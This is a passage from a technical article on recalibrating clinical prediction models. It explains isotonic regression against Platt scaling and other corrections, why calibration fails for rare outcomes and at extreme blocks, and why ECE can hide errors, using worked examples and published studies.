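| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 10 | 5 | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last two columns give the points of the ROC curve. The deaths above a cut-off are 5 minus the deaths below it, and the survivors above it are 5 minus the survivors below it. Because these formulas are linear, they keep straight lines straight. They also flip the plot, so the string pulled tight underneath the first plot becomes the string pulled tight over the ROC curve. The area under this string is 0.90.

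The cut-offs that the correction removes were poor, at least for these patients. A cut-off between patients 3 and 4 flags three survivors and four deaths. The lower cut-off between patients 2 and 3, which remains after the correction, flags the same three survivors and all five deaths.

### What changes with new patients

None of these guarantees holds exactly for patients outside the fitting group. The algorithm merged patients 6 and 7 because one person with a score of 40% died and one with a score of 50% survived. Among the next thousand patients, those with a score of 50% may well die more often than those with a score of 40%. The correction would then give both groups the same risk, even though the network had ranked them correctly.

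The AUROC on new patients can therefore fall. The scikit-learn user guide *Probability calibration* warns that isotonic regression creates ties and so can change the AUROC, but treats the change as within the uncertainty of the model's predictions. That is reasonable when blocks cover a narrow range of scores, but less so when a block covers a wide one.

A block's value is also only an estimate. One death among three patients gives 1/3, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The algorithm chooses the blocks from the outcomes, so the lowest block tends to have fewer deaths than its patients' true risk implies, and the highest block more. The corrected risks therefore tend to be too extreme for new patients.

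Requiring risks to rise with the score limits overfitting. On a public dataset of forest types, Berta and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a method that kept splitting the scores into finer groups without this requirement. As the groups became finer, the unrestricted method kept improving on the fitting data, but its log loss on test data got worse. Isotonic regression stopped splitting at about the point where the test log loss was lowest.

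Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel cite a 2020 proof that, for yes-or-no outcomes, exact calibration on new cases is impossible without knowing the true distribution of the data. An analyst can still show how far the estimate might be off. In 2014, Vovk and Petej proposed a way to do this that fits isotonic regression twice for each new patient.

Suppose a new patient has a score of 35%, between the scores of patients 5 and 6. The analyst first adds this patient to the ten as a survivor, which puts the patient in a block with patients 3 to 5. That block has one death among four patients, so the fitted value is 25%. The analyst then adds the patient as a death instead, which puts the patient in a block with patients 6 and 7. That block has two deaths among three patients, so the fitted value is 67%. If new patients come from the same population as the fitting patients, the value fitted with the patient's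 actual outcome is calibrated. The analyst doesn't know that outcome in advance, so the prediction is a range of 25% to 67%. With thousands of fitting patients, adding one barely changes a block, so the two values are usually close.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel extend the idea to quantities, such as the size of insurance claims, and prove that their intervals shrink towards zero width as the fitting sample grows, provided the ranking assumption holds.

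### A liver-disease model on American data

*A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD* shows, on real data, the gap between results on the patients used for fitting and on new patients. Its model detects fatty liver disease in thin adults from blood tests, blood pressure and age. The model uses boosted trees rather than a neural network, but isotonic regression works the same way for both because it uses only a model's scores.

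The researchers trained the model on health check-ups at a hospital in Huai'an, China, where its AUROC on held-out patients was 0.995. They then applied it to 2,216 people from a national survey in the United States, 345 of whom had the disease. The survey used a different scan to detect fat in the liver and a different weight limit for "thin". They randomly split the survey group in half, fitted isotonic regression on one half and tested it on the other.

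| Second half of the survey | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| Brier score | 0.286 | 0.109 |
| Log loss | 1.253 | 0.388 |

The raw risks were less accurate as probabilities than giving everyone the average risk of 15.6%, which would have scored 0.131 on the Brier score and 0.433 on log loss. The corrected risks scored better than this baseline on both measures.

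The correction slightly worsened the model's ranking, lowering the AUROC by 0.016. Each half had about 172 people with the disease and 936 without, which makes about 161,000 pairs with one person from each group. A never-decreasing correction can change the AUROC only by creating ties, so among the pairs it tied, the model had ordered about 5,000 more correctly than wrongly. A clinic that wants to see the people at highest risk first can avoid this loss by sorting them by the raw score and using the corrected risk only for thresholds and for telling patients their risk.

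The corrected risks were still too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.684 (95% interval 0.540 to 0.829). Their overall level was about right, since the calibration intercept was 0.103 with an interval that included zero. On the half used for fitting, the slope would have been 1 by construction, excluding any blocks with a fitted risk of 0 or 1.

The scikit-learn guide suggests isotonic regression when there are more than about 1,000 samples. This study had 1,108, and the correction still overfitted. Only about 172 of those people had the disease, and the number of cases probably matters more here than the total sample size, as it does when checking calibration.

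The study chose isotonic regression over Platt scaling by comparing their Brier scores on the half of the data used for fitting. Platt scaling could not have scored better there, because it fits a rising curve and isotonic regression finds the rising function with the lowest Brier score on those data.

### Settings that change the result

Textbooks give the same fitted risks for the patients used in fitting, but software also needs rules for assigning risks to other patients. The defaults in scikit-learn, for example, are easy to overlook.

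**Equal scores.** Several patients often have the same score, especially if the hospital's system rounds scores to whole percentages. Suppose patients 3 and 4 both had a score of 20%. A program that happened to put the survivor before the patient who died would give the survivor a risk of 0 and the other patient 1/2, although their scores are the same. scikit-learn (*sklearn/isotonic.py*) avoids this by averaging the outcomes of patients with equal scores before fitting.

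No fitting patient had a score between 10% and 20%, so the least-squares problem does not determine the risk there. A strict step function keeps the lower block's value until the next observed score. scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression* guide instead describes a function that is linear between the two blocks.

| New patient's score | Step function | scikit-learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 17% |
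| 35% | 33% | 42% |
| 55% | 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 100% | no value by default |

With thousands of patients, the gaps between neighbouring scores are tiny, so the choice hardly matters. It can still matter at the high end of the scale, where a model for a rare outcome may have only a handful of patients spread over a wide range of scores.

**Scores outside the fitted range.** The table's last row comes from a default in scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression*. The program returns "not a number" for any score outside the fitting group's range. The analyst can change the setting to "clip", which uses the fitted value at the nearest end of the range, or to "raise", which stops with an error.

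If new patients come from the same population as the fitting patients, a new score has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being higher than all 1,000 fitting scores. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would see about 20 such patients, and they would be the ones with the highest predicted risk. A hospital is safer using "clip" and logging how often it applies. A sudden rise in that number would suggest that the patients or the inputs have changed.

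Many analysts recalibrate a whole model with a tool such as scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* instead of calling the isotonic function directly. The default method is Platt scaling, under the name "sigmoid", so the analyst has to choose "isotonic". The tool clips scores outside the fitted range. By default it also retrains the model on five different parts of the data, which a hospital with a finished network doesn't want. Wrapping the network in the library's FrozenEstimator prevents the retraining, but the analyst then has to make sure that none of the fitting patients were training patients, because the software cannot check this.

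A correction applies only to the network weights it was fitted to, so the analyst has to fit it again after any retraining, even on identical data. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained the same network ten times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The average rank correlation between the patient orderings from two runs, where 1 means the same order, was 0.93 for emergency admissions and 0.59 for admissions due to diabetes.

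The correction is easy to store between retrainings. For the ten patients, scikit-learn keeps eight pairs of numbers, each with the score at one end of a block and that block's risk. Hospital staff can print and read this table, which they can't do with the network.

If the patient with the lowest score survived, isotonic regression gives the lowest block a risk of exactly 0, however few patients it contains. If the patient with the highest score died, the top block gets a risk of exactly 1. A predicted risk of 0 means that death is impossible, so the log loss is infinite if even one new patient with that prediction dies. The calibration slope is also undefined when any prediction is 0, because 0 has no finite log-odds.

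The simplest remedy is to limit the range of the fitted risks. The y_min and y_max settings in scikit-learn do this, but both are off by default. Setting y_min to 0.001 raises any lower risk to 0.1% and doesn't change the other blocks.

Berta and colleagues instead use Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary patients to each block, most commonly one who died and one who survived. The four risks in the example change from 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 to 1/4, 2/5, 1/2 and 4/5. The effect is large because the blocks are tiny. In a block of 500 survivors, the risk would rise only from 0 to 0.2%.

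Smoothing can put the blocks out of order, because it moves small blocks further than large ones. A block of ten patients with no deaths goes from 0% to 8.3%, while the next block up, with ten deaths among 200 patients, goes from 5% to only 5.4%. The analyst then has to run the merging step again. The imaginary patients have a death rate of 50%, which is a poor guess when the outcome is rare. In a hospital where 1% of patients die, a block of 50 patients with low scores and no deaths would get a risk of 1.9%, almost twice the average.

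## When most predictions are close to zero

Half of the ten patients in the worked example died, so the curve was fitted with about as much information at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Few hospital outcomes are that common. When an outcome is rare, a calibrated model gives most patients a risk close to zero, because its predictions must average to the event rate. If 2% of patients have the event, at most 4% of all patients can have a predicted risk of 50% or more, because 4% of patients at 50% risk already bring the average to 2%.

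The real share is usually much smaller. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 and the log-odds scores of patients with and without the event follow bell curves of equal width. After perfect calibration, 10,000 patients would divide roughly like this.

| Risk | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 7,575 | 46 |
| 2% to 10% | 2,069 | 87 |
| 10% to 50% | 347 | 62 |
| Above 50% | 9 | 5 |

Predictions clustered at one end like this are called skewed. Doctors make most of their decisions about the 356 patients in the bottom two rows, so the part of the curve that matters most is based on under 4% of the data. The part above 50% is based on nine patients.

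### Skew that appears only after correction

The raw scores for a rare outcome are not always close to zero. The neural network EchoNext-Mini reads an electrocardiogram and outputs twelve probabilities, one for each of eleven heart conditions and one for having any of them. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran it unchanged on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Here are four of the twelve outputs.

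| Output | Patients who had it | Average predicted risk | Slope | Brier score, relative to giving everyone the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eleven conditions | 47.2% | 44.4% | 0.93 | 25% lower |
| Weak left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 1.15 | 30% higher |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 40.4% | 0.94 | 4.5 times as high |
| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | 0.6% | 38.8% | 1.36 | 30 times as high |

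The combined output was close to calibrated, but the network overestimated the risk of all eleven conditions. It did the same on its own test patients in New York, so the original model already had the problem. Otabor and colleagues found that the network's last layer starts every condition at roughly even odds, although the most common condition in the training data is more than sixty times as frequent as the rarest. Nearly half the patients have at least one condition, which probably explains why the combined output was close to calibrated. A hospital that checked only that output would have missed the overestimates for individual conditions.

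Otabor and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of them isotonic. The first was the prevalence formula with 50% as the old prevalence, which requires only the event rates in the training data. It worked well for most conditions. For pericardial effusion, it lowered the average predicted risk to 2.2%, only 1.6 percentage points above the true rate but nearly four times as high. The second, Platt scaling on local patients, corrected the average, but the Brier score was then only 0.6% better than giving every patient the same risk.

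After such a correction, most predictions are close to zero and few are high. If the scores are again bell-shaped, the AUROC of 0.765 for pericardial effusion implies that only about 210 of the 45,878 patients would have a corrected risk above 5%, and about 15 of those 210 would have the condition. That count is uncertain because most patients had no recorded grade for pericardial effusion, and the study counted them as not having it.

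### The top block

Suppose the 20 highest-scoring patients form the top block and 8 of them had the event. Isotonic regression gives all 20 a risk of 40%, but the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 22% to 61%.

Even this interval is too optimistic, because the outcomes determine where the block begins. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the fitted risk of the highest-scoring patient is the largest of the average outcomes for the top patient alone, the top two, the top three, and so on. Because these averages are noisy, the largest tends to be too high.

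Suppose the top 50 patients all have a true risk of 10%. There is a 10% chance that the top patient has the event, which makes that patient's fitted risk 100%. There is a 9% chance that the top patient doesn't have the event but the second patient does, which makes the top patient's fitted risk at least 50%. Multiplying each chance by its fitted risk and summing down the list gives the top patient an average fitted risk of at least 26%, more than twice the true risk.

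Adding more patients does not fix this. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) notes that the least-squares isotonic estimate is inconsistent at the two ends, meaning that it does not converge to the true value as the sample grows. *Bayesian non-parametric ordinal regression under a monotonicity constraint* (2020) calls this "spiking". A larger sample confines the spike to a smaller share of patients, but they are still the ones with the highest scores.

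Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023) ran into this problem with insurance data in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*. They trained a neural network to predict the size of 683 claims for damaged or stolen motorcycles in Sweden, then fitted isotonic regression to its predictions. The fit had 23 blocks, and a single claim set the value of the top one. They considered this overfitting and merged the top block with its neighbour by hand. The error is more limited in a hospital model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, because a block's value can't exceed 100%, whereas a single large claim can raise it without limit.

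In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) predicted emergency hospital admission within 12 months for British general practice patients aged 65 and over, about 20% of whom were admitted. One of their three models was a neural network that takes account of the order and timing of events in a patient's record. After isotonic regression, its calibration curve was good up to a predicted risk of about 50% but collapsed above that. Platt scaling was steadier. The two simpler models, a logistic regression and a random forest, did not collapse under isotonic regression.

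Aslam and colleagues give two explanations for the problem, and both may be true. They attribute it to the step function's behaviour where high predictions are sparse in their appendix, and to the distribution of the network's raw outputs in their main text. They fitted the correction on a fifth of the training data, roughly 114,000 people, so the problem occurred despite a large sample and a fairly common outcome.

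Other clinical studies also find calibration problems at high predicted risks, though milder ones. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports that isotonic regression lowered the Brier score from 0.057 to 0.049, but the remaining error was mainly in the upper tenths of predicted risk. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* tested a neural model of death after injury and found that isotonic regression brought low risks close to the calibration diagonal at every time point. The results became unstable at 7 and 14 days, when fewer patients remained and some groups were nearly empty.

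Simple corrections can also be unreliable when most predictions are close to zero. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model of serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After a correction to the intercept alone, the model's predictions agreed well with observed outcomes for risks up to 10%, where most children were, but overestimated risk above that. The 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected events ran from 0.50 to 2.00, which suggests there were only about eight events.

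### A bottom block of exactly zero

Isotonic regression assigns the lowest block a risk of exactly zero unless the lowest-scoring patient had the event. In the example of 10,000 patients, about 1,000 typically score lower than anyone who had the event, and all of them receive a predicted risk of 0%, although their true risk is around 1 in 1,500.

If none of the 1,000 patients in a group had the event, a fitted risk of 0% is nearly right, since the upper 95% limit for the true rate is about 0.3%. For a group of 50 with no events, the upper limit is about 6%, but the fitted table shows 0% for both groups.

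The difference between a predicted risk of 0% and 0.07% does not matter for a treatment threshold of 10%, but it matters when a doctor combines the risk with later evidence or tells the patient the number. A positive test multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio, so if the predicted risk is 0%, no test result can raise it.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) measured how often exact zeros and ones cause harm by applying corrections to boosted-tree models on 15 datasets and checking whether the results were too confident in wrong predictions. Six datasets counted as risky with the raw scores, and 11 with isotonic regression. The paper attributes the isotonic result to end blocks that contain only events or only non-events. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurers, also finds overfitting at both ends of an isotonic fit, with more at the lower end.

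### Blocks that are too wide

A rare outcome produces few blocks between the two ends. Every block with a risk above zero must contain at least one event, so the number of different risks cannot exceed the number of events plus one. An isotonic fit to the PRIME-MoE test set with 53 deaths among 14,749 operations could give at most 54 different risks, and in practice it would give far fewer. Rossellini and colleagues prove that yes-or-no data can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) blocks, where n is the number of patients. That would allow about 530 blocks here, so the number of deaths sets the lower limit.

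Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that, for continuous outcomes, the expected number of blocks falls as the data get noisier. In their simulation of 100 observations, making the noise ten times larger cut the number of blocks from 46 to 13. Their theorem does not cover yes-or-no outcomes, but a small calculation shows the same effect for them.

Suppose a network gives one score to 100 patients and a higher score to another 100, whose true risk is twice as high. Isotonic regression merges the two groups whenever the first has at least as many events as the second.

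| True risks | Expected events | Chance that the groups merge |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 4 and 8 | 15% |
| 0.4% and 0.8% | 0.4 and 0.8 | 58% |

The network ranked the patients correctly in both rows, but the correction discards that ranking more often when the outcome is rarer. If the groups at 4% and 8% merge at 6%, a clinic with a threshold of 5% will treat all 200 patients, and a clinic with a threshold of 7% will treat none.

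### Scores above the fitted range

With the usual "clip" setting, every patient who scores higher than anyone in the fitting group receives the top block's risk. Suppose that group's highest score was 62% and the top block is the one with 8 events among 20 patients. New patients with scores of 65% and 95% would both get a risk of 40%.

This affects few people at the hospital that supplied the fitting patients. But suppose a referral centre with sicker patients adopts the model, and 300 of its 10,000 patients have scores in or above the top block's range. The correction gives all 300 a risk of 40%, based on 20 patients from the original hospital. That implies 120 events, but the interval of 22% to 61% corresponds to anywhere from about 66 to 184, even if each score means the same risk at both hospitals. The patients with scores above the old maximum are also likely to be the sickest, so 40%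 is probably too low for them.

The hospital can miss this failure when it tests the correction, because the developers' test patients usually resemble the patients used to fit it. Few of the test patients therefore have predictions in the range where the fit had little data.

### How ECE hides the error

The ECE weights each group's error by its share of the patients. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.002 for 9,500 patients and by 0.20 for the other 500. The ECE is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.012. The Boston intensive care model had about the same ECE after Platt scaling, where it was a sign that recalibration had worked. In this example, however, if the 500 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of 20%, the hospital would expect 200 events among them and see 100.

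A smaller group of high-risk predictions adds even less to the ECE. If 20 of 10,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of zero, they add only 0.0008. A model that predicts a risk of 0% for everyone has an ECE of 0.01 when 1% of patients have the event.

The usual way of grouping patients, by equal ranges of predicted risk, adds to the problem. With ten ranges, 96% of the patients in this section's first table fall in the lowest, from 0 to 10%. Errors in opposite directions cancel within that range, so the ECE does little more than compare the average prediction with the event rate. Berta and colleagues warn that equal ranges work poorly for highly skewed scores.

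Equal-sized groups of patients help, but poor calibration can still go undetected. *TCE* (2023) compared several measures of calibration on datasets with rare outcomes. For one dataset of web pages, both the ordinary ECE and a version with equal-sized groups were small for every model, which would suggest that any of them was safe to use, but a measure based on statistical tests indicated that none was well calibrated.

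The study of emergency admissions shows the same disagreement on real patients. These are its results on 63,347 test patients after Platt scaling.

| Model | ECE | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.013 | 0.817 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 0.009 | 0.759 | 0.710 |
| Neural network | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.702 |

The neural network is the best calibrated of the three by ECE but by far the worst by slope. Errors at the extremes strongly affect the slope but add little to the ECE when most predictions are near the average. A slope of 0.391 is still surprising, because Platt scaling sets the slope to 1 on the patients used to fit it. Aslam and colleagues applied one version of Platt scaling to the raw probabilities instead of the log-odds, which could explain some of the gap.

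Rossellini and colleagues prove that the ECE of isotonic regression on new patients shrinks towards zero as the fitting group grows, assuming only a yes-or-no outcome and independent patients from one population. It is the first such guarantee to assume nothing more. The bound shrinks slowly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it falls with the sixth root of the number of patients, so halving it takes 64 times as many. Because the bound limits only the average error, the top block can still be badly wrong if few patients are in it.

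### Checks that show the high-risk end

On an ordinary calibration plot, three quarters of the patients in the example would fall in the leftmost 2% of the horizontal axis. A logarithmic scale gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the step from 1% to 10%, so an error by a factor of four looks equally large at every level of risk. The log-odds scale does nearly the same and also keeps high risks readable. Neither scale can show a risk of exactly zero, so the analyst has to list those patients separately.

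If the analyst sorts the 10,000 patients by predicted risk into ten groups of 1,000, risks in the top group range from about 5% to more than 50%, which is too broad to show an error at 40%. The analyst can split that group further or form groups with equal numbers of events instead. With 200 events, ten groups of 20 events each would fall mostly in the risk range where most events occur.

The most direct check for error above the decision threshold compares expected and observed events among the patients the model would flag. In the example, 356 patients have a risk above 10%, and about 67 of them have the event. The observed rate would be 19%, with an interval of about 15% to 23%, so this check could detect an overestimate of a quarter or more. Above 50%, the same check would use nine patients and could detect almost nothing.

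Some authors build this emphasis into the ECE itself. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) proposes reweighting it so that the large group without the outcome no longer dominates, and mentions another version that covers only the model's most confident predictions. Both suit rare outcomes better, but a single number still cannot show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

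All these plots should show the number of events and the interval next to each point. An ECE reported without event counts or intervals can depend on groups that are almost empty, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the errors of such groups as highly variable.

### Whether to correct the high end at all

With very few events, a correction can add more error than it removes. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, studied this for continuous outcomes, such as rainfall that may exceed a safety limit. Their method separately corrects the predicted chance of crossing the limit and the predicted size of the excess.

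The simulations used fitting samples with 5 to 200 expected cases above the limit and repeated each setting 50 times. With about five cases and predictions that were already right, the full correction raised the measure of error (0 is perfect) by 0.261. When the predictions had a moderate error, it still raised the measure slightly, by 0.023. When they had a strong error, the correction helped even with five cases.

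They also tested a cautious version that moves each prediction only part of the way to its corrected value. With m cases above the limit, it moves the prediction m/(m + 50) of the way, or about 9% for 5 cases, 50% for 50 and 80% for 200. In the setting with nothing to correct, this cut the harm from 0.261 to 0.0075. Their remark that sparse tails favour no recalibration describes how this rule works and is not a finding that correction always fails when events are few.

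The second correction has no counterpart in hospital models that predict a yes-or-no outcome such as death, because the outcome has no size. The first is ordinary calibration, but Shahroudi and Kull fit it with a smooth three-parameter curve, not isotonic regression. The trade-off still applies, since a handful of events is enough to detect a large error but not a small one. Shahroudi and Kull also expect isotonic regression to need this kind of restraint more than their curve does, because its steps can be far from the true values in small samples.

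*Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) tested how isotonic regression affects ranking quality when events are few, using general benchmark datasets. On 3 of 11 datasets, it made a model's rankings noticeably worse. One of those datasets had a typical count of 5 events per label, but two others with counts of 5 and 6 improved, so no fixed minimum number of events separated good results from bad. The paper uses five-fold cross-validation to choose between isotonic regression and other options, including no correction. This rule did not do significantly worse than the raw scores on any of the 11 datasets.

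### Remedies and what they cost

The top block in the earlier example has 8 events among 20 patients. We assume the block below it has 16 events among 80 patients, the overall event rate is 2%, and Platt scaling would give the top 20 patients an average risk of 30%.

| What the analyst does | Risk for the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the isotonic fit | 40% |
| Merges the top two blocks | 24% |
| Adds one imaginary patient with the event and one without | 41% |
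| Adds ten imaginary patients at the overall event rate | 27% |
| Moves 8/58 of the way from the Platt risk to the isotonic one | 31% |
| Reports a band | 22% to 61% |

Merging narrows the interval to between 17% and 33%, but it underestimates the risk of the top 20 patients if they really are at higher risk than the 80 below. A protocol with a threshold of 30% would now flag nobody. Merging by eye also lets an analyst choose the result. Wüthrich and Ziegel suggest choosing the merge by cross-validation, though they did not do so themselves. A simpler safeguard is to fix a minimum number of patients per block before looking at the outcomes.

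Smoothing with one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event slightly raises the top block's value, which is usually too high already. Adding imaginary patients at the overall event rate lowers it, but the analyst has to decide how many to add, and ten is no more correct than five or twenty.

*Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* describes another kind of smoothing, which adds a small amount to the lowest-scoring patient's outcome and subtracts it from the highest-scoring patient's before fitting. If the amount is 0.5, an event in the highest-scoring patient counts as half an event, so one person can no longer set the top risk to 100%. A lowest block of 1,000 patients without events would get a risk of 0.05% instead of zero, close to the true rate in the earlier example. The analyst again chooses the amount.

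A parametric tail replaces the top steps with a smooth curve, such as a logistic one, and keeps isotonic regression for the rest. The curve uses data from patients with lower scores to help estimate risk at the top, and it keeps rising beyond the highest fitted score, so two very sick patients with different scores no longer get the same risk. But its shape is an assumption, and there are too few events at the top to test it well. The curve must also not start below the last step, or a patient with a higher score could get a lower risk.

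Shahroudi and Kull move part of the way, starting from the original predictions. Starting there would be a mistake for a network trained on balanced data, because its raw risks may be many times too high. Starting from the Platt risks, as in the table, avoids this.

The best remedy is to collect more events, where a hospital can. To estimate a risk of 40% to within five percentage points, the top block needs about 370 patients. If 20 of every 10,000 patients score that high, that takes about 185,000 patients. Reaching that number requires either many years of data, which brings drift, or data from several hospitals, which brings differences between them. If staff must establish outcomes by hand, for example by reading charts or ordering scans, they can check every high-scoring patient and only a sample of the rest. Selecting patients by score does not bias the estimated risk at a given score.

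When none of this is possible, the hospital can report a band instead of a single number. The method that fits isotonic regression twice for each new patient gives one directly. A band of 22% to 61% is enough to make a decision when the threshold is 10%, because the whole band lies above it. If the threshold is 50%, it falls inside the band, and the doctor has to decide on other grounds.

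## Choosing between isotonic regression and simpler corrections

Isotonic regression can be very inaccurate where events are few. Simpler corrections are more stable because they fit a single curve to all patients, but that curve may have the wrong shape. The choice therefore depends on how unusual the shape of the miscalibration is and how many events the hospital has for fitting the correction.

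### Six corrections, from least to most flexible

In the table, p is the risk the network predicts and L is its log-odds. Each formula gives the log-odds of the corrected risk.

| Correction | Corrected log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Error it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-anchoring | L − log-odds of the old prevalence + log-odds of the local prevalence | None, if the hospital knows its prevalence | A prevalence shift |
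| Intercept only | a + L | 1 | Risks too high or too low for everyone |
| Temperature scaling | L / T | 1 | Risks too extreme or too modest around 50% |
| Platt scaling | a + b × L | 2 | Wrong level and wrong spread |
| Beta calibration | c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) | 3 | Different errors at low and high risks |
| Isotonic regression | Any function that never decreases | Up to one risk per event, plus one | Any error that keeps patients in order |

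Re-anchoring and the intercept-only correction both add the same constant to every patient's log-odds. Re-anchoring calculates the constant from two prevalences and is right only if nothing except prevalence has changed. The intercept-only correction estimates it from local outcomes, so it also works when, for example, a new treatment has cut everyone's odds by the same factor.

Temperature scaling, which comes from networks that choose between many classes, divides a network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, a T above 1 pulls every risk towards 50%, which rarely suits a hospital model. In the earlier example, 800 invented patients had a predicted risk of 5% and 8% of them died, while 200 had a predicted risk of 40% and 28% of them died. The best T for these patients is about 1.18, which changes the predictions to 7.5% and 41.5%.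 The higher prediction moves further from the observed 28%, and the model now predicts 143 deaths where 120 occurred. Adjusting only the intercept would leave the original predictions unchanged, because they already added up to 120 deaths. Platt scaling gives the observed rates of 8% and 28%.

Platt scaling works badly if the analyst fits it to the predicted risks instead of their log-odds. The corrected log-odds are then a + b × p, where p is the predicted risk, and no choice of a and b leaves a perfectly calibrated model unchanged. For example, a curve that is right at 1% and at 50% changes a correct 10% to 2.3%.

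Beta calibration, in the form given by *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), adjusts low and high risks separately. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, it changes a predicted risk of 5% to 4.9% and one of 90% to 74%. When a and b are equal, it is the same as Platt scaling. Because b multiplies ln(1 − p), which is almost zero for small risks, a hospital whose predictions nearly all lie below 10% cannot estimate b.

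Unlike isotonic regression, Platt scaling and beta calibration normally leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Shape against sample size

Suppose that in a group of 10,000 patients, routine sedation raises the scores of many at low risk to about 30%. No two-parameter curve can fit the resulting error.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Observed risk | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
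| 5,000 | 2% | 2% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 10% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 1,500 | 30% | 12% | 17.5% | 12% |
| 500 | 60% | 40% | 34% | 40% |

Platt scaling fits a single sigmoid curve to all patients, so it can't correct every risk group exactly. A clinic that applied a 15% threshold to the Platt-scaled risks would flag the 1,500 patients in the third row, whose real risk is 12%.

The advantage of isotonic regression shrinks as the sample gets smaller. In the last row, its typical error from chance is about 2 percentage points, while Platt scaling has a typical error of about 6, nearly all because it fits the wrong shape. With only 500 patients in total, 25 of them in the last row, the typical errors are about 10 points for isotonic regression and 9 for Platt scaling. A real network's predictions are also spread along the whole scale instead of falling into four groups, so isotonic regression has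 to find the groups too.

Simple corrections also need enough events. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 10 events, its 95% interval is about ±0.62, so the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of nearly two. With 50 events, the interval is ±0.28, a factor of 1.3. The 95% interval for the slope with 50 events is about ±0.19 if the AUROC is 0.85, and wider if the AUROC is lower.

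### The first comparison by sample size

The common advice to use isotonic regression above 1,000 cases goes back to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*. They trained ten kinds of model on eight problems, two of them medical, with 4,000 training cases each. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on separate sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases, and measured the squared error on test data.

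In this comparison, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for all nine kinds of model when the fitting set was smaller than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was as good or better. To guard against overfitting, Platt's method also replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. With 50 events and 950 non-events, an event counts as 0.981 and a non-event as 0.001.

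The better correction also depended on the shape of the error. Boosted trees rarely predicted risks near 0 or 1, which produced an S-shaped calibration curve that Platt scaling fits well. Naive Bayes, which treats all inputs as independent, pushed risks towards 0 and 1, and isotonic regression corrected this better than Platt scaling once there were enough cases. The neural networks were already well calibrated, so neither correction helped them much, and both made the predictions worse when the fitting set was small.

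These findings are a poor guide for rare hospital outcomes. On average, 27% of cases in the eight problems were positive, so 1,000 cases contained about 270 events. A hospital where 2% of patients have the event would need about 13,500 patients to record as many events. The good calibration of networks trained on 4,000 cases in 2005 is also little evidence that today's much larger networks are well calibrated.

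### Newer benchmarks

The largest comparison so far favours smooth curves. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of corrections and ranked them by how much each lowered the Brier score on test data. It covered nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a dataset, and 1,159 of them had two-class outcomes. A correction applied to a model's scores cannot add information about who is at higher risk, so a lower Brier score must come from better calibration. The Brier score also reflects any loss of ranking information caused by the correction.

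For two-class outcomes, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling (a related logistic method). Standard isotonic regression did worse than a variant that replaces its steps with sloping lines. Platt scaling fitted to the probabilities made predictions worse on the largest group of datasets, which is consistent with the earlier example in which 10% became 2.3%.

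The benefit of correction depended on the model. On 104 tabular datasets, the best correction beat about 60% of its competitors and the uncorrected predictions beat about 50%, so correction made little difference. For image networks, the uncorrected predictions beat fewer than 20% of their competitors. The image result comes from only 13 experiments, eight of which used breast or pneumonia images.

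*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion and recommends isotonic regression for most uses. Isotonic regression had an average ECE 22% better than that of Platt scaling, and it did better in 18 of 20 conditions on synthetic data. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement, since Berta and colleagues found that step-like corrections also did well on the ECE in their experiments but worsened the Brier score.

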